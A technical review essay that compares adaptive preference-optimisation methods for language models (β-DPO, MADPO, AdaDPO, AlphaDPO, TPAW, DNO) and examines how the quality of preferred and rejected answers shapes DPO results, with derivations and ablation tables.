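Filtering contributed more in the smaller model and dynamic β more in the larger one.

Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40 per cent high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2 per cent for DPO, 34.9 per cent for β-DPO and 16.8 per cent for the per-pair version. Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the formula can even make β negative, and training then favours the rejected answer. With a = 0.6, this happens when a margin is more than 1.7 below the running average. A single pair's margin is much more likely to fall that low than the average margin of a 64-pair batch.

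### Margin Adaptive DPO: weights from a reward model

Rho adapts to individual pairs without changing β. His method, MADPO, first trains a separate reward model on the preference data. The difference d between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers then sets a weight on the pair's DPO loss:

L = −w(d) · log σ(βh)

w(d) = σ(c·d) / σ(d) if d is above −τ, and 1 otherwise

The factor c is largest for pairs with similar scores, equals 1 when the difference reaches the threshold τ, and falls below 1 beyond it. The intention is to amplify subtle preferences and damp obvious ones. These are the weights for a maximum c of 4 and τ = 7, values that Rho used in one test, with a minimum c of 0 and a moderately sharp transition added for illustration:

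| Reward model's margin, d | −10 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 0.66 |

Pairs at d = −1, where the reward model mildly disagrees with the label, change the most, losing 93 per cent of their weight. Subtle pairs with a plausible label gain only about a third more weight. Much of what Rho calls amplification may therefore consist of ignoring doubtful labels. Pairs with strong disagreement keep their full weight, because the formula would otherwise give them enormous weights.

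MADPO does little to restrain reward margins and enlarges some of them. Its damping is weak because the weight is at least one half for any positive d. If people disagree about a pair in the proportions that the reward model predicts, damping lowers the optimal margin by at most log 2, or about 0.69. Amplification multiplies the optimal margin by c, so a pair with d = 1 gets an optimal margin of about 4. If all labels on a pair agree, the margin has no finite optimum at any positive weight.

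The ablation fits this reading. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 posts, judging each pair of summaries in both orders. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, across several sampling temperatures:

| Method | Net win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45 |
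| Damping only | 48 to 52 |
| Amplification only | 80 to 83 |

Adding damping to amplification gained 5.2 points when the model always chose the most likely token, but made no clear difference at higher temperatures. The full method beat β-DPO by 2 to 11 points.

### AdaDPO: a larger coefficient for the preferred answer

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, start from an asymmetry between the two answers. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be their probabilities and m the reward margin. The derivative of log P is 1/P, so the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities have these sizes:

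|∂L/∂P⁺| = β · σ(−m) / P⁺

|∂L/∂P⁻| = β · σ(−m) / P⁻

With P⁺ = 0.10 and P⁻ = 0.02, the gradient is five times larger for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. If P⁻ then falls to 0.002, the ratio rises to 50. By this measure, DPO pushes a rejected answer down harder as its probability falls.

AdaDPO leaves the rejected answer's coefficient at β and changes the preferred answer's:

β⁺ = β · sg[ (P⁺/P⁺_ref) / (P⁻/P⁻_ref) ]

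The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training software treat the bracket as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by changing the coefficient. This version balances the gradients with respect to the ratios P/P_ref. A version without the reference probabilities exactly balances the gradients above, and the two performed almost identically.

However, the asymmetry depends on measuring change in probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters, and a small change in log P changes P by P times as much, which cancels the 1/P. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are already balanced for log-probabilities. If an update raises log P⁺ and lowers log P⁻ by 0.01 each, P⁺ in the example rises by about 0.001 and P⁻ falls by about 0.0002, a fifth as much. In practice, AdaDPO gives the preferred answer extra weight once the model has begun to favour it.

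The exact ratio is also unusable for long answers. If h is 40, the bracket equals e⁴⁰. The experiments therefore use the average log-ratio per token and cap the result at 2. For two 200-token answers with h = 40, the preferred answer's coefficient is only 1.22 times β, which is nowhere near an exact balance. Loosening the cap allows a closer balance but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval:

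| Cap | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 43.7 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 34.9 |

This suggests that modest extra weight on the preferred answer produced the benefit. It doesn't refute the idea of balancing gradients, because large coefficients destabilised training.

Such a weight could counter gradient entanglement. In the earlier invented pair, with squared gradients of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, DPO changes the preferred answer's log-probability by −1 unit per update. Doubling the preferred answer's weight makes that change 2 × 4 − 5 = +3 units. The rejected answer's log-probability also rises, but only by 1 unit, so the margin still widens. Chen and colleagues leave this possible benefit for future work.

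They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and report the best result for each method on each benchmark:

| | Before training | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 28.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.3 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.58 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

The differences between DPO and AdaDPO are roughly as large as the sampling error. The reward margin grew more under AdaDPO, but that margin includes AdaDPO's larger coefficient, so the two curves are on different scales. These results don't show that AdaDPO restrains reward inflation.

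### AlphaDPO and γ-PO: a target margin for each pair

Some methods keep β fixed and subtract a target γ from the margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − γ)

With a positive target, training keeps widening a pair's margin for longer. At a margin of 3, the weight on the pair is 0.05 without a target and 0.12 with a target of 1. Unlike IPO, this loss doesn't penalise margins above the target, so adding a target makes margins wider than they would be under the same loss without one. The paper's own method, γ-PO, replaces the uniform target with a dynamic one.

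AlphaDPO also adapts the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, built it on SimPO, a 2024 method that drops the reference model and uses β times the average log-probability per token as the reward. If u is the resulting margin, the AlphaDPO loss is:

L = −log σ( u − sg[γ + α · M*] )

M* is DPO's implicit reward margin for the pair, measured against a reference model and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. With γ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, a pair two standard deviations above the mean has a target of 0.8, and a pair two standard deviations below it has a target of 0.

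AlphaDPO therefore keeps widening the margin on pairs that the model already separates well, whereas MADPO shifts training away from them. Yet both beat their baselines. Standardising keeps AlphaDPO's average target at γ, so the adaptive part changes which pairs training emphasises without limiting the overall margin.

The ablation used length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The Llama pairs came from a newer dataset, ranked by a stronger reward model:

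| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, fixed target | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| AlphaDPO | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| Without standardising M | 56.5 | 32.1 |
| With γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| Without the stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 |

Without the stop-gradient, the model can lower its loss by making the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one, because this shrinks the target. Llama's score collapsed without the stop-gradient.

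Wu and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation by testing four checkpoints from a run. AlphaDPO's win rate still fell modestly as the model moved further from the reference. Its KL divergence was about the same as SimPO's or slightly lower.

### POWER-DL: labels that change during training

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) introduced POWER-DL, which changes the labels. The slope of the loss at reward margin m is still σ(m) − η, but η is now an adjustable label instead of a share of people. If the model gives a pair a margin of −3 and the label is 1, the slope is −0.95, so training pushes hard to reverse the model's ranking. Lowering the label to 0.3 changes the slope to −0.25, which makes the push weaker. POWER-DL adjusts labels gradually in this way so that untrustworthy pairs lose their influence.

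A label below 1 gives the margin a finite optimum, as label smoothing does, whereas a weight on the loss does not. Adapting labels can therefore limit margin growth as well as shift training emphasis between preference pairs. However, if the model is confidently wrong about a pair, its predictions may shift a correct label toward the wrong answer. POWER-DL also changes the training objective, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

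### TPAW: two weights for self-play

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, aim to reduce SPIN's instability. Their method, TPAW, uses the three most recent versions of the model both to write rejected answers and as reference models. For each version j, the reward is r_j(y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_j(y|x)]. The loss for a standard answer y and a generated answer y′ is:

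L = −Σ_j b_j · log σ( a_j · r_j(y) − r_j(y′) )

The response weight, a_j, is 6 if the standard answer's reward is zero or negative and 1 otherwise. The weight works like DPO-Positive with a penalty coefficient of 5. It restrains the form of inflation in which the margin grows while the preferred answer becomes less likely. With the response weight, the standard answers' reward rose and ended positive instead of continuing to fall below zero.

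The player weight b_j is proportional to exp(−m_j/2), so the reference version with the smallest margin m_j gets the largest weight. The three weights add up to one. The three margins differ only in their fixed reference models, so they have the same gradient. When the response weights are all 1, the player weights therefore change the size of a pair's update but not its direction.

A pair might start an iteration with margins of 0, 2 and 3 against the newest, middle and oldest versions of the model. SPIN uses only the newest version and gives the pair a weight of 0.50. Averaging over all three versions lowers the weight to 0.22, because the margins against the older versions still include past progress. The player weights raise it to 0.35. Using several versions therefore reduces repeated training on pairs the model has already learned, but the player weights partly reverse this effect.

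To test each component, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. It started at about 51 per cent accuracy:

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 53.75 | 54.36 | 53.75 | 54.59 |
| TPAW | 54.13 | 55.19 | 56.56 | 56.94 |
| Without response weight | 54.13 | 56.18 | 55.42 | 55.42 |
| Without player weight | 54.13 | 55.65 | 56.40 | 55.95 |
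| Without either weight | 54.36 | 55.95 | 55.42 | 55.65 |
| Without the team | 53.30 | 55.12 | 55.19 | 55.65 |

In the last iteration, removing the response weight lowered the accuracy score by 1.5 points, and removing the player weight lowered it by 1.0. The standard error of each score is about 1.4, and in iteration 2 all three versions with a weight removed scored higher than the full method. The paper lists slightly different TPAW scores for the first two iterations in another table. The reward curves are better evidence for the response weight than the accuracy scores are.

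After training on general dialogue, TPAW outscored SPIN by an average of 0.9 points across six standard benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.15 with the Qwen model.

### How carefully did researchers tune the baselines?

An adaptive method has extra settings to tune. If its developers tune them but leave the baseline at a default β, some of the gain may come from the tuning.

| Method | Settings tried for the fixed baseline | Extra settings tried for the adaptive method |
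|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | DPO, mostly at β = 0.1 | Scaling factor, share of pairs removed |
| MADPO | DPO at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | Threshold, maximum c |
| AdaDPO | DPO with four values of β and four learning rates | Cap |
| AlphaDPO | SimPO at β = 2, 4, 6 and 8, with six targets | α |
| TPAW | SPIN's official settings | Both weights, team size |

The fairest comparison is between AdaDPO and DPO, since both were tested with the same 16 combinations of β and learning rate. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them and the higher raw win rate in 9. Its best length-controlled win rate was less than two points above DPO's best, which suggests that methods of this kind can improve only a little on a well-tuned fixed β.

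The β-DPO paper also reports that a dynamic β beat static values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on the dialogue data. But in the tests on mixtures with high-gap pairs, DPO appears to use the default β of 0.1, and the paper's experiments favour a larger β for such pairs. A better fixed value might have reduced β-DPO's advantage over DPO on those mixtures.

AlphaDPO used β = 10 in two of its four main experiments, which is outside the range listed for SimPO. It beat SimPO by an average of 2.3 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and some of that lead may come from the larger β.

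Rho tested MADPO and the competing methods with the same three values of β, but the results still depended heavily on β. With β fixed at 0.1 and a maximum c of 2, MADPO's net win rate was about 39 per cent, below that of tuned DPO. Raising the maximum c to 6 increased the win rate to 58.7 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent or more that the amplification-only version reached with tuned settings.

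For TPAW, Li and colleagues compared settings on GSM8K, the benchmark they also used for the ablation. The strength they chose for the player weights scored 56.94 per cent. Of the other three strengths, two did worse than equal weights and one matched them. The gain at the chosen strength therefore looks more like noise than a reliable benefit.

### Does a larger fixed β prevent reward hacking?

If adaptive coefficients mostly redistribute effort, raising β for every pair might be a simpler way to restrain the model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire when reinforcement learning follows DPO.

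They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They then trained each model on GSM8K problems against the average score of three small reward models, while separately measuring accuracy. Their damage measure is based on this gap:

gap = (current proxy reward / starting proxy reward) − (current accuracy / starting accuracy)

The denominators use absolute values plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Total damage is the area under the gap over the run, counting only the parts above zero. It rose with β:

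| β in DPO | 0.31 | 1.00 | 2.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a large β makes the model's answers less varied, which concentrates them where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit. In their measurements, disagreement did rise with β, but the variety of the models' output, measured as entropy, was almost identical after DPO. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what they propose.

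The damage measure is also fragile. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that accuracy grew proportionally more than the proxy reward. In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by roughly one ten-millionth. The damage score ignores all negative values, so a chance result in the first measurement could make that run look safe.

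The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO's β, because the penalty during reinforcement learning was proportional to β too. The model with the largest β therefore had tighter constraints in both stages. The result is a reason to test a large β before relying on it, but it doesn't establish that a large β in DPO causes later reward hacking.

The best β also varied across other experiments. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), the best β in a sweep was 0.5. Tang's best tool-calling model used 0.2, and Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold rating at 0.002 when training on fresh pairs. The common default of 0.1 can therefore be several times too small or too large, and an adaptive method that beats it may do so only because its average β is better.

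## Does the preferred or the rejected answer matter more?

Several adaptive methods gained only two or three points over a well-tuned baseline. Changing the answers in the training pairs can have a larger effect. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, with β fixed at 0.1, changing the answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26 to 37 per cent.

### Varying one answer at a time

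Every run by Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from two public datasets, 41,633 from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. Each prompt had five answers, which a 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted from best to worst. One series of runs always preferred the best answer and changed the rejected one. The other always rejected the worst answer and changed the preferred one. These are the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs, with the reward model's mean score for each answer:

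| Preferred / rejected | Preferred score | Rejected score | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
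| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the preferred answer clearly mattered more. Raising its score by 4.0 points added 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the rejected answer's score by 5.3 points added only 2.9. Per point of reward score, changing the preferred answer had about five times the effect. On Open Assistant 2, better preferred answers raised the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9, and changing the rejected answers made little difference.

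Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend for the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, however, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval rose at every step as the rejected answers got worse, although some increases were as small as 0.1 points. On IFEval, the rejected answer had a larger effect than the preferred answer, 1.4 points compared with 0.9. The evidence that the preferred answer matters more is therefore strongest for AlpacaEval, which, like the reward model that sorted the answers, measures general preference.

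### Holding the gap constant

A better preferred answer also widens the gap to a fixed rejected answer, so the first experiment can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Preferred score | Gap to rejected answer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |
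| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |

Improving both the preferred and the rejected answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the gap between them was about 3.5, and by 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. Widening the gap without changing the preferred answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one comparison (from 31.6 to 33.0) and by 0.8 points in the other (from 28.4 to 29.2).

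Even the weakest pairs, with preferred answers scoring −6.59, lifted the win rate well above the starting model's 12.7.

### How frequent good answers strengthen the gradient

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how much one training step changes an answer's implicit reward. In their idealised model, the change is proportional to:

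frequency of the answer in the data × (its true win rate − the win rate the model predicts)

Before training, every reward margin is zero, so the model predicts a win rate of 50 per cent for every answer. Training therefore pushes four times as hard on an answer that truly wins 90 per cent of its comparisons as on one that wins 60 per cent. The push doubles if the share of pairs containing the answer doubles, and it is zero if the answer never appears.

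This explains why good answers should appear often, but not why the preferred answer should matter more, because an answer that wins only 10 per cent of its comparisons gets an equally strong push downwards.

The formula also doesn't account for the parameters that answers share in a real model. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely, as predicted. But after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely.

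In a toy problem for studying better sampling, each answer is a number and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The model draws answers from a normal distribution whose mean is δ standard deviations from the target. Training can compare two random draws, or compare one random draw with the best of K draws. For large K, using the best of K draws instead of a second random draw multiplies the average curvature of the loss by about (δ² + 1)/2. More curvature usually makes the optimum easier to find.

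At δ = 3 the curvature is five times as large, but close to the target it falls by about half. Good samples therefore help most when the model is still far from the target. The corresponding result for the gradient is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, replacing UltraFeedback's preferred answers with the model's own highest-scoring samples. The resulting model won 52.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After a second round, it won 58.6 per cent against the same baseline.

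### Rejecting the model's own answers

Pan and colleagues also analyse the case in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. Their proof approximates DPO's weight on a pair with reward margin m:

σ(−m) ≈ ½ − m/4

The constant ½ multiplies the gradients of both answers. On the rejected side it averages to zero, as in SPIN's first update, which leaves the fine-tuning gradient on the preferred answers. The m/4 part, applied to the rejected answers, averages to the gradient of a KL penalty. Together they give:

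∇L ≈ (β/2) · ∇( −E[log π(y⁺|x)] + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

The first term in brackets is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The approximation holds only for small margins. At a margin of 2, it gives a weight of 0, but the true weight is 0.12.

To test the result, Pan and colleagues compared this form of DPO with further fine-tuning on the best answers. The last row of the table repeats the earlier run that rejected the worst stored answers:

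| UltraFeedback, best answers preferred | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, model's new answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst stored answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The first two methods differ by less than two points on every benchmark, as the theory predicts. But the last row complicates the claim that rejected answers have limited influence. With the same preferred answers, rejecting bad answers from other sources instead of the model's own gave scores about 3 points higher on MMLU and IFEval and 4 points higher on TruthfulQA.

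The TSO experiments point the same way. Chen and colleagues trained their 66-billion-parameter model for one round with preferred answers from people and a 175-billion-parameter model. They took the rejected answers from one of eight models at a time, including the model in training:

| Rejected answers from | Source's AlignBench score | Trained model's score on an in-house benchmark |
|---|---|---|
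| Model 1 | 5.63 | 4.09 |
| Model 2 | 5.64 | 4.09 |
| Model 3 | 6.08 | 4.12 |
| Model 4 (itself) | 6.21 | 3.90 |
| Model 5 | 6.28 | 4.09 |
| Model 6 | 6.43 | 4.12 |
| Model 7 | 6.92 | 4.10 |
| Model 8 | 7.13 | 4.05 |

The model scored 3.87 on the in-house benchmark before training and 3.90 after training with its own answers. The other seven sources of answers gave scores of 4.05 to 4.12. Using the model's own answers therefore removed most of the gain but did not lower the score, although Chen and colleagues call the result "reverse alignment" and describe a significant deterioration. They also claim that sources slightly better or worse than the model work best, but the differences among the other seven are too small to support this.

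Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to reject all of its own answers undoes its earlier alignment. Pan and colleagues' theorem suggests a simpler explanation. When the rejected answers are the model's own, DPO starts out close to fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and a model that has already been fine-tuned extensively may gain little from more fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on the same preferred answers would have tested this explanation.

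Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment on programming. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using correct programs by GPT-4o as the preferred answers and programs that failed at least one test as the rejected ones. In all 18 combinations of model and source, rejecting a smaller model's failed programs worked better than rejecting the trained model's own. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching from its own failed programs to those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent.

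Cai and colleagues think that a model's own failures are often near misses, which give DPO little contrast with the correct program. Among failures from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using those to which the reference model assigned lower probability as rejected answers gave 63.1 per cent accuracy, against 61.9 for those with higher probability. But using gibberish of the same length did little better than further training on the preferred answers alone, so a useful rejected answer also has to resemble an attempt at the task.

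### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model. Its hypothesis is that the difference between two answers can be enough to learn from, even if neither is better than what the model already writes. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' description of the preferred answer's quality as an upper limit on what the model can learn.

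In one test, they counted bold section headings in answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 per answer on average:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model's output more like the examples, but DPO increased its use of headings far beyond theirs, until almost every word was a heading. If developers had used headings as a stand-in for clear structure, this would have been severe overoptimisation.

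Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model that Pan and colleagues also used. One small model wrote all the preferred answers and an even smaller one wrote the rejected answers. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preferred / rejected answers from | Score of preferred source | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B / 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
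| Llama 3.2 3B / 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B / 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs: strong models, GPT-4o as judge | | 63.0 |

Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model helped to improve Tülu in preference training, even though that model scored 11 points below Tülu. Fine-tuning on Qwen answers helped only if the Qwen model that wrote them was stronger than Tülu. *Olmo 3* reports a similar contrast with more capable models. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B made the Olmo reasoning model worse, but the same answers became useful when paired with much worse ones.

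Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o scoring answer quality from 1 to 5. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred answers helped until they reached about the level of the model in training, and made little difference after that.

Tülu became worse after training on two pairings, in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32-billion model and the 14-billion model respectively. Both answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does more harm when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then lowers the probability of good behaviour.

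They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, in which each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle to the correct vector. Training moves the student's vector in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's. The teachers' shared errors cancel out, and the difference points partly towards the correct vector. Training therefore improves the student unless the teachers' other errors reinforce the student's own. When the vectors have more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of random teacher pairs with 70 and 60 per cent accuracy can improve a student with 80 per cent accuracy.

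### Do the findings conflict?

The optimum that Pan and colleagues derive for DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the ratio of preferred to rejected frequencies, raised to the power 1/β. It allows both a ceiling and improvement from weak pairs, depending on where the rejected answers come from. In this invented example, β is 1 and the model already writes better answers than the preferred source:

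| Share of answers (%) | Model before | Preferred source | Weaker source | After rejecting weaker source | After rejecting model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 40 |
| Fair | 50 | 50 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Good | 40 | 10 | 5 | 51 | 10 |

Good answers are rare in both outside sources but twice as common in the preferred one, so training the model to reject the weaker source makes it write more good answers. If the rejected answers are the model's own, the model ends up copying the preferred source and gets worse. In that case it can do no better than the preferred answers, as in the fine-tuning theorem. At β = 0.1, full optimisation would strengthen both effects, giving 96 per cent good answers in the first case and almost 100 per cent poor ones in the second.

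The experiments may also cover different ranges of quality. Rejected answers would matter little in Pan and colleagues' experiments if most of the quality gaps between preferred and rejected answers were already past the point where Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off. Preferred answers would matter a lot there if many were worse than the starting model's. Neither explanation is confirmed, because the two groups scored answers on different scales and Pan and colleagues don't report a score for the starting model's answers.

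Strong preferred answers were not essential even on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs brought Tülu to 36.1 on that benchmark, close to the 36.5 from Pan and colleagues' best-against-worst pairs. However, Geng and colleagues used about 271,000 prompts, more than six times as many as Pan and colleagues, so the extra data may have made up for the weaker preferred answers.

Weak pairs carry another risk, because DPO amplifies every difference between the two sources, including differences in style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single habit predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the habit appears in a share p⁺ of preferred answers and p⁻ of rejected ones, the accuracy is:

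½ + ½ · |p⁺ − p⁻|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. By Pan and colleagues' formula with β = 1, a model that used bullet points in half its answers would come to use them in 90 per cent.

Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset written by many models and regenerated its answers with one fixed pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. But the fixed pairs produced larger reward margins and higher ranking accuracy during training, which is reward inflation caused by the choice of data. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part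 of the lost improvement for most of the models tested.

Geng and colleagues also used fixed pairs, and their models improved, including a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0. Curci and colleagues used different prompts and mostly different models, so it is unclear when the difference in quality outweighs the difference in style.

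## Should the preferred answer be a standard answer or the model's own?

Outside answers, which here means answers written by humans or by a teacher model, can be better than anything the model in training would write. But the model in training may assign them low probability, and raising that probability can change its answers to unrelated prompts.

Relying on the model's own answers limits what it can learn. If the model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, eight samples contain a correct solution only about 8 per cent of the time, so even the best sample is usually wrong. At a success rate of 30 per cent, eight samples contain a correct solution 94 per cent of the time, so an outside solution adds much less.

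The disadvantage of using outside answers depends on their perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model gives each token a probability of about one in ten. A 20-token refusal with a perplexity of 10 has a log-probability of −46, while one with a perplexity of 1.5 has a log-probability of −8. With β at 0.1, raising the first refusal's probability to match the second's would require an implicit reward of 3.8.

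Improbable text also produces larger updates. The model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.9 when p is 1/10 but only about 0.33 when p is 2/3. The updates change parameters that also affect the model's answers to other prompts.

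### Removing the teacher's answers

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested the value of outside answers in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). The theory behind DNO treats preference training as a game between two models. In practice, it is repeated DPO with these steps in each round:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplies a sixth.
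2. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6.
3. Each answer that scores at least 5 becomes the preferred answer in pairs with answers at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough if the model's answer beats GPT-4o's.
4. The model trains on these pairs, with its version from the start of the round as the reference.

Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method in a separate set of runs:

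| | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | Average answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always preferred | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer scored higher | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |

Without GPT-4o's answers, the length-controlled win rate fell by 6.9 points, but the raw rate fell by only 0.9. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, the length-controlled rate fell by 14.1 points while the raw rate rose by 1.9. The benefit of GPT-4o's answers therefore depends on the length correction, which Tsai and colleagues did not validate for answers as long as those from the full method.

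Average length doesn't fully explain the result, however. In another run, the model wrote three answers per prompt instead of five, and GPT-4o still supplied one. The trained model's answers averaged 2,700 characters, close to the 2,648 without GPT-4o's answers. The raw win rates were also close, at 41.4 and 40.9, but the length-controlled rates were 46.0 and 37.0. A few very long answers can distort an average, so comparing answers of matched length prompt by prompt would be more informative.

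Removing GPT-4o's answers changed the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. In the full run, GPT-4o's answer was preferred in 31 per cent of pairs and rejected in 21 per cent, so leaving it out would eliminate about half of the pairs and their training updates.

Tsai and colleagues name two controls they did not run. The first is ordinary DPO on stored pairs with the same training budget as the ablation. Ordinary DPO had scored 37.02, almost the same as DNO without GPT-4o's answers, but with a different budget. The second is ordinary DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with a matched number of updates, to test whether writing new answers in later rounds adds anything. They also did not try fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers alone.

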